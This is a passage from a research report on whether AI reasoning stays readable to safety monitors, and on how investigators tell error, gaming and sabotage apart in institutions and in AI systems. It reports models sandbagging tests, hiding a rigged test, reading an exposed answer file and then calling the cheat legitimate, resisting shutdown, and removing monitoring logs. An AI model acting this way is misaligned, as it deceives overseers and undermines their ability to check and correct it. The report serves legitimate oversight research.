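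OpenAI compared scores from a grader that could see the reasoning with scores from one that couldn't. They agreed about as often as a pair of graders that both lacked the reasoning and had slightly different instructions from each other.

That rules out a large effect, but Redwood Research's reviewer points out that two graders without the reasoning could plausibly disagree 3% of the time, which would hide an extra 1% caused by the reasoning. The reviewer suggests a more informative figure:

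average difference in reward between graders with and without the reasoning / standard deviation of the reward

Averaging over several versions of the instructions would reduce the effect of their wording. The result would show how large the reasoning's influence is compared with the ordinary variation in rewards, which is what training responds to.

### Tracking monitorability during training

A grader's scores can depend on a model's reasoning without making that reasoning less useful to a monitor. To check whether it has become less useful, the developer can save copies of the model throughout training, give each the same test tasks, and record how well a fixed monitor does on each copy's reasoning. The monitor has to stay the same because a better one could hide a decline in the reasoning's usefulness.

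OpenAI's monitorability score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also reran the training and found no effect on the score. It did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so the evidence for that model is weaker. A flat score could mean that the exposure had no effect, or that it prevented an improvement.

Anthropic's figures are less reassuring. In one safety test, researchers tell a model to secretly carry out a harmful side task while doing its main task. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning in 74% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 26%. Anthropic suggested that the drop might result from the newer model's early training on the reasoning of previous models, and from its occasional habit of writing reasoning-like text in its answers.

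The larger grading error, which Anthropic had not disclosed when it offered that explanation, could also be a cause. But the two models differ in many ways, and this before-and-after comparison has no control group. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning.

Anthropic also tested whether Opus 4.6's reasoning contained useful information that people couldn't read. It trained one copy of the underlying model on the reasoning from 11,000 mathematics episodes, and another on paraphrases of that reasoning. A paraphrase keeps the ordinary meaning but should remove most information hidden in the choice of words or punctuation. The two copies did about equally well on a mathematics test, so the useful content was probably in the plain meaning. This is good evidence against a hidden code in mathematical reasoning, but the test wouldn't detect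 anything the model left out of its reasoning.

### How much harm a small exposure could do

Redwood Research's reviewer largely agreed with OpenAI that the exposure was unlikely to have done serious damage. The evidence removed about 80% of the concern the reviewer would otherwise have had about deploying the models. The remaining concern is about effects too rare to show up in either the grader comparison or the monitorability score.

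Suppose a model's reasoning mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowers the reward only in those. The affected grader scored 1.5% of all episodes, so the share in which the reasoning changes the reward is

0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁵

or about one episode in 67,000. The review prints this as 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is ten times too high. The printed figure is correct for a different case that the reviewer considers, in which the reasoning changes the reward in 1% of the affected episodes.

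Even such a small share could be a lot of training. The reviewer guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process.

| Affected episodes in which the reasoning changes the reward | Share of the whole run | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 billion |
| 0.1% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 150 million |

The reviewer argues that the larger amount could exceed the amount of reinforcement learning in almost any study of how quickly monitorability declines. The correction weakens this argument for rare remarks about power but doesn't refute it. If episodes average 10,000 tokens, 150 million tokens is 15,000 episodes that all discourage the same kind of remark.

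OpenAI gave a reasonable answer to the argument from scale, based on experiments in which it deliberately trained on the chain of thought. Various properties of the reasoning did not change, even though all but one of the experiments involved more affected samples than any of the released models. The reviewer found this compelling for the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But training may change some properties faster than others, so the reviewer wanted similar experiments on rare remarks about a model's goals.

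Reading old episodes would also help. If 0.1% of the affected episodes contained such remarks at the start, a random sample of 3,000 early episodes would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The sample has to come from early in the affected training, because later episodes would contain few such remarks if training had already discouraged them. OpenAI may have done something like this. Its staff told the reviewer that they thought the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons.

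The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that training had suppressed such remarks. If it had, a monitor would probably still catch a harmful action, because the model's reasoning would refer to the action. The bigger loss would be early evidence that something was wrong with the model's goals. Later models trained on its outputs could also inherit the problem.

How reassuring this is depends partly on how much one trusts OpenAI. The reviewer thought the findings looked very reasonable if the undisclosed facts supported them, but said they would not convince someone who suspected OpenAI of reporting evidence selectively.

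### Declines without any exposure

Redwood's reviewer also warned against focusing too much on accidental grading, because other parts of training may do more damage. Rewarding a model's answers can affect its reasoning even if the grader never receives it.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, tested this by training small models on three tasks: writing programs, solving mathematics problems and translating mathematical statements into the proof-checking language Lean. Each task had a loophole that let bad work earn a full reward. A monitor read the prompt and the reasoning, but not the answer, and judged whether the model was using the loophole.

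In mathematics and Lean, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply even when the reward depended only on the answer. When the researchers also rewarded the model for reasoning that the monitor approved of, accuracy fell further in all three settings.

The models had about seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. The researchers had also encouraged the models to use the loophole in two settings, through hints in the mathematics prompts and some earlier training on programming. The experiment therefore shows that a decline can happen without any exposure, but not how often it happens in commercial training.

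Their theory explains why a reward for good answers doesn't guarantee readable reasoning. They prove that the most a monitor can gain in accuracy by reading the reasoning as well as the prompt is

√(2 × I)

where I is the information that the reasoning adds about whatever the monitor is looking for, measured in natural units. If I is 0.02, the gain is at most 20 percentage points. If I falls to 0.005, it is at most 10 points. A reward for the answer alone doesn't depend on I, so training can reduce I without losing any reward. Reasoning can even help a model solve a task and still contain nothing about the particular fault the monitor is meant to find.

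The monitor can also cause a drop in accuracy. Anwar and colleagues distinguish between a monitor failing to interpret the reasoning and failing to recognise the fault. A developer can start by giving the same text to a more capable monitor. If it finds the faults the first one missed, the text still contains the information and the developer can replace the monitor. If it doesn't, the text may no longer contain the information.

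Other evidence suggests that monitorability depends on more than keeping graders away from the reasoning. Golechha, Black and Bloom at AISI compared two training runs and found that the reasoning matched the model's output less well in the run with a penalty for moving away from the original model, though two runs are too few to establish a cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can both increase a model's control over its reasoning text. OpenAI's researchers expect monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent, but acknowledge that their measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability. AISI's tests of unreleased models also suggest that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

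### Restoring monitorability

A developer who finds a decline may be able to reverse part of it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the output that follows. The model attempts each task several times, and the reward for one attempt is

log(P_own / P_average) / length of the output

Here P_own is the probability of the output given the reasoning from the same attempt, and P_average is the output's average probability given the reasoning from each attempt. If P_own is 40% and P_average is 10%, the reward is positive. If the reasoning from every attempt predicts the output equally well, the reward is zero.

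This method trains on the chain of thought, which developers usually avoid. But the reward doesn't include any monitor's verdict, so the training doesn't teach the model to satisfy a particular monitor. The researchers also focused the training on the least informative reasoning and limited how much the model could change the output that follows from a given piece of reasoning.

Researchers tested the method on models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less informative. One model wrote programs that often passed the visible tests without solving the problem. Another answered customers' questions and often denied that a product had a defect.

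| | Programming, before | Programming, after | Customer support, before | Customer support, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour | 86.3% | 26.6% | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Monitor's catch rate | 1.4% | 37.4% | 39.5% | 93.1% |
| False alarm rate | 2.9% | 3.9% | – | – |

For customer support, the table gives misbehaviour as a share of conversations about defective products. The researchers reported the monitor's overall accuracy there instead of a false alarm rate, and accuracy rose from 75.4% to 98.4%.

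In 1,000 programming attempts, the monitor would have missed about 851 bad programs before the extra training and about 167 afterwards. Most of that drop came from the model misbehaving less. If the monitor had caught the same 1.4% of bad programs as before, it would have missed about 262 after the training. It still misses more than 60% of the remaining bad programs.

Without the limit on changes to the output, the monitor caught more of the bad programs (54.5%), but false alarms rose to 20.1% and the model solved far fewer problems correctly. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the gains, because when the researchers rewarded length instead, the catch rate reached only 3.9%.

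The new reward could become a poor measure too. In their earlier paper, Anwar and colleagues told a larger model that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of its chains of thought that stated the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%, but the estimated information increased only modestly. A judge found deliberate gaming in about 1% of cases. Developers who use this method should therefore evaluate it by the monitor's catch rate and false alarm rate on cases kept out of training.

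Anwar and colleagues say further work is needed to show whether the gains survive more training and deliberate attempts to evade a monitor. They also started with large losses that they had created themselves. Nobody has shown that the method would bring back the rare remarks that worried Redwood's reviewer, and a developer who had never seen those remarks would struggle to tell whether they had returned.

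## Telling decline from sabotage in institutions

An organisation that knows a target helped weaken a check still has to find out whether anyone wanted the check to fail. A loan reviewer who reads too fast and one who takes bribes to pass forged payslips may leave identical files, but only the bribed reviewer needs the forgery to stay hidden. If the bank's software catches it, the bank won't pay out the loan and his plan fails. The hurried reviewer loses nothing when the software catches a forgery he missed, because the file still counts towards his target.

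When someone has weakened a check, an investigator can ask whether that person's plan would still have worked if somebody else had found the fault the check missed. If so, the person either accepted the check's failure, which is gaming, or didn't notice it, which is unintended decline. If not, the person wanted the check to fail, which is sabotage, even if the motive was as ordinary as money or sales.

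### Four signs and how they mislead

A saboteur's need for the fault to get through leads to four signs.

| Sign | Why sabotage tends to produce it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The misses are selective | Only certain faults have to get through, and a general failure would attract attention | Hurried people also miss particular faults, the ones that take longest to find |
| Someone hides the failure | Discovery by any route ruins the plan | People also hide shortcuts and honest mistakes, out of embarrassment or fear |
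| The check works better under observation | The saboteur waits until it is safe | Almost everyone takes more care when somebody is watching |
| The weakness outlasts the target | The target was never the reason | Habits and bad training outlast targets too, and a saboteur may stop when a change brings attention |

Unlike sabotage, unintended decline tends to affect everyone under the same target, to happen without much effort to hide it, and to ease when the target changes.

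Selectivity is the easiest of the four to measure. Suppose a reviewer usually catches 80% of forgeries but has passed all eight forged files from one mortgage broker. At his usual rate, the chance of that is 0.2⁸, or about 1 in 390,000, so something about those files must be different. The broker may use a better forger. The investigator can test this by submitting forgeries of the same quality under another broker's name. If the reviewer catches 80% of those, forgery quality isn't the explanation. He may be taking bribes, or he may have dealt with this broker for ten years and stopped checking the payslips.

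The same comparison makes the third sign more useful. If the whole team catches more forgeries during an announced audit, that is ordinary diligence, but it is harder to explain why one reviewer improves only on one broker's files.

### The waiting lists at Veterans Affairs

Gaming produces some of the signs of sabotage, as a scandal at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) showed in 2014. The VA runs hospitals and clinics for veterans, and it set them a target of seeing patients within 14 days. For established patients, it counted the wait from the "desired date", the day the patient wanted to be seen. The record of waits was also supposed to warn managers when a clinic had too few doctors.

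Many schedulers at the VA's medical centre in Phoenix, Arizona, looked up the next free appointment, asked the patient whether it would suit, and entered that day as the desired date, so the computer recorded a wait of zero. Investigators asked 40 primary care schedulers and supervisors there, and 30 said they based the date on availability, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014). The director had claimed that 86% of primary care patients were seen within seven days of the desired date, but the investigators put the figure at 59%. The director had also claimed that 50% of new patients were seen within 14 days, while the investigators estimated 16%.

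About 1,400 veterans were on the official waiting list, and the investigators found more than 3,500 others who were waiting but not on it. They identified 28 patients with clinically significant delays, six of whom had died, but could not establish that the delays caused the deaths.

Some of the evidence looked like deliberate concealment. Staff kept printouts of patients' requests in drawers, sometimes for weeks, and later destroyed them. Separately, 1,046 waiting-list entries did not reach the VA's national system for almost a year. There were also allegations of a secret list that protected managers' bonuses.

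The FBI and the inspector general's criminal investigators jointly examined these allegations, interviewing 190 current and former employees and searching about a million emails and other files. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Administrative Summary of Investigation* (2017) found no evidence of a coordinated scheme by managers to create a secret list or manipulate the waiting times. Staff had destroyed the printouts after adding the patients to the official list, because the pages contained personal information. A single faulty entry had blocked the transmission to the national system, but the original entries were still on the Phoenix system. A support specialist thought it unlikely that anyone in Phoenix had blocked the transmission on purpose, because that would have taken extensive knowledge of the software.

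The investigators found that junior schedulers had manipulated dates, and blamed a confusing measure, poor training, miscommunication and bad practices that had been common across the VA for years. Waiting times made up only about 8% to 10% of the director's performance rating.

This doesn't fully clear the managers. On one internal messaging system, the messages of three senior staff were no longer available. A former head of medical services had told a doctor that schedulers must never use the "next available" function, because it was "a killer on the 98% performance standard". Another department head told staff to pick a day within the 14 days, and a senior leader copied on the instruction admitted that he probably should have replied. The VA Office of Inspector General found in 2014 that executives knew about the improper practices. The evidence better fits managers accepting a misleading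 record than deliberately creating it.

Schedulers who knew what they were doing are best described as gaming the measure. Some changed dates to keep their appointments off a report that went to supervisors, and this would have worked even if head office had learned of the long waits from a survey of patients. But this is close to sabotage, because the report was itself a small check and they wanted it to miss their appointments. Other schedulers were not gaming at all. Ten of the 30 in Phoenix said somebody had taught them to enter the next available date.

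### The same false date for different reasons

Investigators found the same variety of reasons elsewhere. *IG Reports Detail Which VA Facilities Doctored Patient Wait-Times* (Military.com, 2016) describes several of the cases. In Rochester, New York, supervisors had misunderstood the procedure and trained their staff to enter the wrong date. A worker in Danville, Illinois, set waits to zero without being told to, because she feared that managers kept a blacklist. Schedulers in White River Junction, Vermont, largely agreed that supervisors had told them to record false waits. The Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that handles whistleblowers' complaints, described a scheduler who learned the practice in Austin, Texas, and continued it in San Antonio because he assumed his new managers wanted it.

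All these people could have produced the same computer entry, and only interviews and emails could tell them apart. Of 77 completed investigations, 25 found no irregularities and 18 found intentional misuse, according to the medical news service MDedge. The other 34 found irregularities but not intentional misuse.

How widely a practice has spread is also an imperfect guide. In the Department of Veterans Affairs' *Access Audit* (2014), 13% of schedulers said they had received instructions to enter a date other than the one the patient wanted. At least one scheduler said so in 76% of the 140 main facilities, which sounds like pressure from a national target. But auditors interviewed about 23 schedulers per facility. If the instructions had been spread evenly, the share of facilities with at least one report would have been about

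1 − 0.87²³ = 96%

The lower figure suggests that the instructions clustered under particular supervisors, although having few interviews at some facilities would also reduce it. The auditors did not ask why staff broke the rules, and they warned that they could not identify deliberate deception from their findings.

The VA case also shows why a problem that persists after its target is removed need not be sabotage. In 2014 the VA removed the 14-day goal from employees' performance contracts. Two years later, GAO found that schedulers were still entering wrong dates that understated waits, and officials attributed the errors to confusion over an outdated policy. *Military.com* reported in *5 Years After Nationwide Scandal, VA Still Struggles to Track Wait Times* (2019) that a 2018 audit of about 667,000 appointments found errors in 8%.

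Some of the pressure had also remained. Draper (2019), in *Veterans Health Care*, testified that the VA had been publishing waiting times for every facility since November 2014. An investigator should find out whether the target has really gone and whether anyone has retrained the staff before she treats persistence as suspicious.

### Two gaps between the laboratory and the road

Car makers have produced large differences between laboratory and road results in two ways, one of which was mostly gaming and the other sabotage. The first involves carbon dioxide (CO₂). Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019), in *From Laboratory to Road*, compared official figures for new European cars with fuel records and road tests for about 1.3 million vehicles. They calculated

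gap = (road emissions − official emissions) / official emissions

The gap between official and road emissions grew from about 8% for cars from 2001 to 39% for cars from 2017. Official emissions fell by 30% over that period, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre, but road emissions fell by only about 10%.

Several studies they cite attribute most of the growth in the gap to makers optimising cars for the test and exploiting loopholes in its rules. For example, the laboratory simulates the resistance a car meets on the road using values the maker supplies. Independent organisations measured higher values. Some of the gap had more innocent causes, such as air conditioning, which uses energy on the road but is switched off during the test.

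We would expect this pattern if a whole industry were responding to the same target. The gap grew in all 15 data sources, from eight countries. Official emissions fell by about 1% a year before the European Union set binding limits in 2009, and by about 3% a year afterwards. The gap stopped growing after 2015, when manufacturers had met that year's limit and didn't face the next one until 2020. Closer scrutiny and falling diesel sales may also have contributed to the levelling-off, which makes it weaker evidence.

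Carmakers also didn't need to hide the gap between official and actual emissions. Researchers had been publishing it since 2012, yet the official figures still counted towards the limits. The carmakers' plan worked even after outsiders had found the fault, so most of this was gaming. A new laboratory test narrowed the gap but did not close it. For cars registered in Germany, the gap grew from 8% in 2018 to 14% in 2022, according to e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*.

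The second case involves nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported road tests of two Volkswagen diesels that had passed the American laboratory test. On the road, the cars emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the legal limit. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a supposed repair.

A faulty part could also have caused high emissions, so the size of the gap did not prove sabotage. California's regulator retested the repaired cars on the road and in a modified laboratory test, and their emissions were still too high. In September 2015, when American regulators refused to approve the next year's diesel models, Volkswagen admitted that its software recognised the official test and reduced emissions only during it. The US Environmental Protection Agency said that about 482,000 cars in the United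 States were affected and emitted up to 40 times the limit. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges, including obstruction of justice over documents its employees had destroyed.

Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests was sabotage, even though the company presumably would have preferred a cheap engine that passed honestly. It needed the test to miss the emissions because it couldn't legally have sold the cars otherwise. But the software would have had no purpose if regulators had abolished the limit, so the sabotage would not have outlasted the target. The fourth sign fails whenever somebody disables a check to meet a target.

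Both kinds of car performed better in the laboratory than on the road, so that gap could not distinguish them either. Testers learned more by changing a detail of the test that should have made little difference to a car not designed to cheat. An investigator can do something similar at the bank by running the same audit on an unusual day, or by submitting planted forgeries through a different branch.

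### What monitoring deaths can and cannot reveal

Statistics can show that something is wrong without showing whether anyone intended it. *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied the same monitoring method to two British cases: the Bristol Royal Infirmary, where too many babies had died after heart surgery, and Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered his patients.

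The method works much like the cumulative sum the bank used to track its reviewers' findings, except that it tracks patients' deaths. "Risk-adjusted" means the calculation accounts for how likely each patient was to die anyway, so a doctor doesn't trigger an alarm just for having very old or very sick patients.

The method could have raised an alarm in both cases before the authorities acted. Its inputs are deaths and expected deaths, so poor surgery and murder could produce the same total. *Shewhart's Forgotten Lessons* (*The Lancet*, 2001) applies one kind of control chart to both cases, and that kind of chart can't distinguish a badly run unit from a killer either.

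Investigators needed more than death counts to tell decline from sabotage in the Bristol and Shipman cases. The public inquiry into Bristol estimated that 30 to 35 more babies had died there between 1991 and 1995 than at a typical unit. It found that the staff cared about their patients but were poorly organised and worked badly as a team. In Shipman's case, detectives had a forged will, morphine in patients' bodies and medical records that he had altered. A jury convicted him of 15 murders in 2000, and investigators suspected many more. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Dealing with uncertainty in medical murder cases* (2022), statisticians argued that better monitoring could have saved some of his victims. That is a good argument for monitoring, because an alarm is useful even if it only shows investigators where to look.

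### When a cluster becomes an accusation

The opposite mistake is to treat an unusual number of deaths as proof of murder. In an ordinary murder case, investigators know that somebody killed the victim and have to work out who. Green, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, point out that when hospital deaths raise suspicion, investigators may not know whether anyone was killed at all, so they also have to consider other plausible reasons for the deaths. The report, written for the Royal Statistical Society, followed several disputed prosecutions.

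One of the best-known cases is Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse. *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (Gill, Fenton and Lagnado, 2021) recounts that police arrested her in 2001, she received a life sentence, and a court declared her innocent in 2010. An expert at her trial had put the chance that she was present at so many deaths and emergencies by coincidence at 1 in 342 million.

Even if that figure had been right, it would have measured how often an innocent nurse would see such a coincidence, not the chance that she was innocent. Confusing these two probabilities is called the prosecutor's fallacy. To judge her guilt, the court also needed to know how rare it is for a nurse to murder patients, and how well the other evidence fitted each explanation.

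The calculation also depends on what people count. Richard Gill, a statistician who helped clear de Berk, explains in Leiden University's *‘In a normal murder case, you actually have a body’* (2023) that investigators who have only a suspicious cluster may assume there is a murderer and concentrate on evidence that supports this. Similarly, if the bank's auditors recheck 60 of a suspected reviewer's files and only ten of each colleague's, they will probably find about six times as many missed forgeries in the suspect's work, even if everyone is equally careful. They should recheck the same number for each reviewer, without knowing whose files they are reading.

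Large organisations also produce striking coincidences. If a bank has 500 honest reviewers, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of showing a suspicious-looking pattern, there is a 63% chance that at least one will show it. A reviewer who handles the most difficult files, or works when the bank is busiest, is more likely to show it than the rest. Because it is easy to mistake such coincidences for wrongdoing, the Royal Statistical Society's *RSS publishes report on dealing with uncertainty in medical “murder” cases* calls on all parties in these trials to consult professional statisticians.

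### Combining the signs

Bayes' theorem shows how much each sign should change an investigator's mind. In its simplest form, it is

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence under sabotage / chance of it otherwise)

Suppose that 1 in 200 weakened checks is the result of sabotage. Concealment appears in 60% of sabotage cases and in 5% of the others, where people are hiding mistakes or shortcuts. Among 1,000 weakened checks, five are sabotage, and three of those involve concealment. Of the other 995, about 50 involve concealment. If an investigator finds concealment, the probability of sabotage is therefore

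3 / (3 + 50) ≈ 6%

Saboteurs were 12 times more likely than others to conceal something, but sabotage was so rare that about 94% of the people who concealed something were not saboteurs.

Now suppose she finds a second sign, independent of the first and 25 times more likely under sabotage. The odds of sabotage rise from 3:50 to 75:50, a probability of about 60%.

That result depends heavily on the signs being independent. A reviewer who has grown too friendly with a broker might approve the broker's files without proper checks and hide this, without wanting forgeries to succeed. If concealment and selective misses often occur together for reasons like this, the misses add less evidence of sabotage once she knows about the concealment. If they are then only three times as likely under sabotage as without it, the probability of sabotage is about 15%.

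The starting figure, the share of weakened checks that are sabotage, matters just as much. With both original signs, the probability of sabotage is about 13% if that share is 1 in 2,000 and 94% if it is 1 in 20. The right figure is hard to know and varies from place to place. The VA investigations can't provide it, because investigators went to sites that already faced allegations, and at 18 of them found mostly intentional misuse of a measure rather than sabotage. An investigator should therefore calculate the result for several starting figures, chosen before looking at a particular suspect.

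She should also count evidence against sabotage. If she searches properly and finds no concealment, the probability of sabotage falls from 0.5% to about 0.2%, because 95% of innocent cases involve no concealment, compared with 40% of sabotage cases.

The bank can then base its response on how likely sabotage is and how much harm a mistake would do. At 6%, it can copy the records and ask another team to reread the files, which does little harm to an innocent reviewer. At 60%, it has good reason to take the broker's files away from the reviewer while it looks for payments or messages. It doesn't yet have good reason to dismiss anyone, because it would dismiss four innocent people for every six saboteurs.

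## Telling error from intent in AI systems

An investigator who suspects a human loan reviewer can search for payments or messages. With an AI agent, she can restart it from the same point with one detail changed and repeat this hundreds of times, which is impossible with a person.

Suppose a software team asks an agent to make a program run faster, and the agent removes a step that logs each action for a monitor. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating such incidents, explains that the right safeguard depends on why the agent did this. If the agent was only trying to save time, a simple filter that blocks destructive changes until a person approves them should be enough. If it was trying to hide its actions from the monitor, it would look for a way round the filter, and the team would need stronger and more expensive protection.

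### What intent can mean for a model

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition of intent that outsiders can test by watching behaviour. Under this definition, an agent intends an outcome if it would have been equally willing to do something else had the outcome been guaranteed anyway.

In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were going to get it anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, since he would still light the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. Steps towards a goal also count as intended, so a robot that resists being switched off because it has to fetch coffee intends to stay on.

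The software team can apply this definition by giving the agent altered versions of the same job.

| What the team tells the agent | If it still removes the logging step | If it now leaves the step alone |
|---|---|---|
| Another program will delete the log unread, though writing it still takes time | The missing log was probably not the reason | The missing log was probably part of the reason |
| The program is already fast enough with logging on | Speed was probably not the only reason | Speed was probably the reason |

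Writing the log must still take time in the first version. If the team switched logging off, removing the logging step would no longer make the program faster, so an agent optimising only for speed would also leave it in place.

An agent may also have several reasons for an action, none of them sufficient alone. Ward and colleagues deal with this by guaranteeing several outcomes at once and looking for the smallest set that changes what the agent does.

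The test can misidentify intent because models also react to wording. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user, since it refused when the user didn't need teaching. More likely, it refused because the extra sentence made the danger more obvious.

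The definition also doesn't cover what the agent knew. Bob knew about the car, and an agent might know that the monitor needs the log but remove the step for speed anyway. The test can therefore help to separate sabotage from gaming and unintended decline, but it can't separate those two from each other, because they differ in what the agent knew.

The word "knew" is imprecise when applied to a model. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, one part of a model may drive an action while another part represents disapproval of it. The essay therefore treats a motive as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour in many situations.

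### Reading the reasoning, then changing the task

Researchers have begun to investigate why real models act as they do, and call this work model incrimination or model forensics. *Model Incrimination* describes how investigators read a model's chain of thought to form hypotheses about why it acted, then test them by changing the prompt or the environment. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues tried this in four situations.

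| Situation | Model and conduct | Change | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A maths test with a penalty for high scores | DeepSeek R1 gives wrong answers on purpose | Make clear that nobody is asking for a low score | 60.5% | 4.2% |
| A note admits that somebody rigged a test | DeepSeek R1 hides the rigging | The note comes from an employee, not an earlier copy of R1 | 46.9% | 7.4% |
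| A guessing game with unreliable hints and an exposed answer file | Kimi K2 Thinking reads the file | Make the hints reliable | 76.8% | 8.1% |
| A funding email for a company that helps a government track an ethnic minority | Kimi K2.5 warns the investors | Remove the ethical problem | 65% | 35% |

In the maths test, R1 found documentation saying that developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50% and would remove its knowledge of arithmetic. R1 made deliberate mistakes, which is known as sandbagging. This looked like self-protection, but in its reasoning R1 repeatedly considered whether the user wanted it to do badly.

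The researchers therefore tried to remove the confusion but keep the threat. In one version, they cut a sentence about deployment from the prompt, lengthened the documentation and labelled the threat as a note for developers. In another, they moved the threat to a record of deleted text, with a note that the policy still applied but models weren't supposed to see it. If R1 had been protecting itself, it should have kept failing, but it mostly stopped.

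A more obvious change, telling R1 in the prompt that the aim was to measure its maximum ability, could have misled the investigators. *Why did my model do that*, a later version of the same work, reports that R1 still sandbagged in 34.9% of runs after this change. In its reasoning, R1 mentioned the statement but gave more weight to the documentation. An investigator who looked only at the rate might have concluded that R1 understood the request and was protecting itself.

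The rigged test gave a different result. According to the note, an earlier copy of R1 had made the questions too easy so that nobody could properly assess models for use in autonomous weapons. The researchers then asked R1 whether it had noticed anything suspicious. If R1 had answered "no" mainly out of concern about weapons, it should have answered "no" almost as often when an employee had rigged the test.

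Singh and colleagues also considered whether R1 trusted its earlier copy more than the employee. R1 expressed doubt about the note in 12.2% of runs when it came from the copy and 16.6% when it came from the employee, a difference too small to explain the result. When they made R1 write its reasoning without sentences about the earlier copy, the rate of concealment fell from 46.9% to 33.0%. They concluded that R1 was trying to be consistent with what it took to be its own past conduct. This motive is strange, but R1 had understood the note and hid its contents.

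The guessing game comes close to Ward and colleagues' test. Kimi K2 Thinking had 15 guesses to find a number from 1 to 1,024, and 30% of the hints were wrong. When the hints were reliable, the model could always find the number honestly in at most 11 guesses by halving the range each time. It then rarely read the answer file, so it had probably been reading it to get the right answer.

After Kimi had cheated, the researchers asked it whether its solution was legitimate, and its answer was yes in 16 of 20 cases. When they presented the same conduct as somebody else's, its answer was never yes. This resembles Bentley's finding that people who distort decisions to suit a measure come to believe in the measure more strongly.

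The funding email shows why a model's own account of its motives isn't enough. When Kimi K2.5 had to justify its edits, it cited protecting investors every time and ethics 84% of the time. But removing the ethical problem had about three times as much effect as removing any other single reason.

Testing one factor at a time can also mislead. Changing the company's location from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the rate of warnings only from 65% to 59%. After the researchers removed several stronger reasons for the warnings, the same change lowered the rate from 19% to 3%.

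### The dispute over o3

When Singh and colleagues made the same changes to the maths test for OpenAI's o3, the model's sandbagging fell from 31.6% to zero. They wrote that ambiguous instructions fully explained both models' behaviour, although they couldn't read o3's full chain of thought. A researcher who had worked on earlier tests of o3 objected, and the two sides debated it publicly.

The critic argued that some combination of changes will nearly always make bad behaviour disappear, so its disappearance is weak evidence that the model was confused. Singh's side replied that they had designed the changes for R1 and applied them to o3 without searching for a set that worked. That is a fair answer to the charge of searching, but the changes could still have worked for a reason other than clearing up confusion. For example, o3 may have read the label "for developers" as an instruction to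 ignore the threat.

They also disagreed about what o3's pattern of sandbagging meant. In the earlier tests, o3 sandbagged when a high score would stop its deployment, but not when the only consequence would be lost points or an updated spreadsheet. Singh's side replied that confusion could explain this too. The prompt said that the researchers wanted to see whether the model could be deployed, so only a threat about deployment conflicted with the prompt.

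The critic then ran each combination of prompt and consequence 200 times. Trivial consequences led to no significant sandbagging under any of seven prompts. More serious consequences still led to sandbagging under many prompts that didn't mention deployment. Singh's side accepted that this answered their objection and withdrew the claim that confusion fully explained o3's behaviour.

The evidence supports the critic's limited claim that some of o3's sandbagging was meant to secure deployment. Confusion remains the best explanation for R1's behaviour, but nobody has established how much of o3's sandbagging it explains.

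Researchers have had a similar argument about models that resist being shut down. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems when it received a warning that its next request would shut down the machine. The researchers had told it to allow this, and it complied immediately in 84% of 1,000 runs. When they added that shutdown took priority over the maths, it complied every time, even when they also said that a newer model would replace it. By the rule of three, the model's true rate of resistance under those instructions could be as high as 0.3%.

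Palisade Research, which first reported the behaviour, found in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* that clearer instructions reduced it in OpenAI's models but often didn't end it. Google DeepMind tested Palisade's wording and found it less effective than its own, which shows how sensitive the models are to phrasing. One critic of the Google DeepMind study pointed out that a clear instruction may outweigh a motive without removing it. An investigator who stops bad behaviour by forbidding it more clearly therefore can't conclude that there was no motive behind it.

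### Measuring whether a model follows the grader

An investigator can avoid some of these problems by changing what a model believes instead of what its instructions say. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, used this approach to measure reward-seeking, meaning how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describe the method:

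1. Write many fictional documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.
2. Write a matching set with the two preferences reversed.
3. Train one copy of the model on each set.
4. Give both copies the same test and compare what they do.

The measure is

grader gap = rate when the grader favours the behaviour − rate when the grader opposes it

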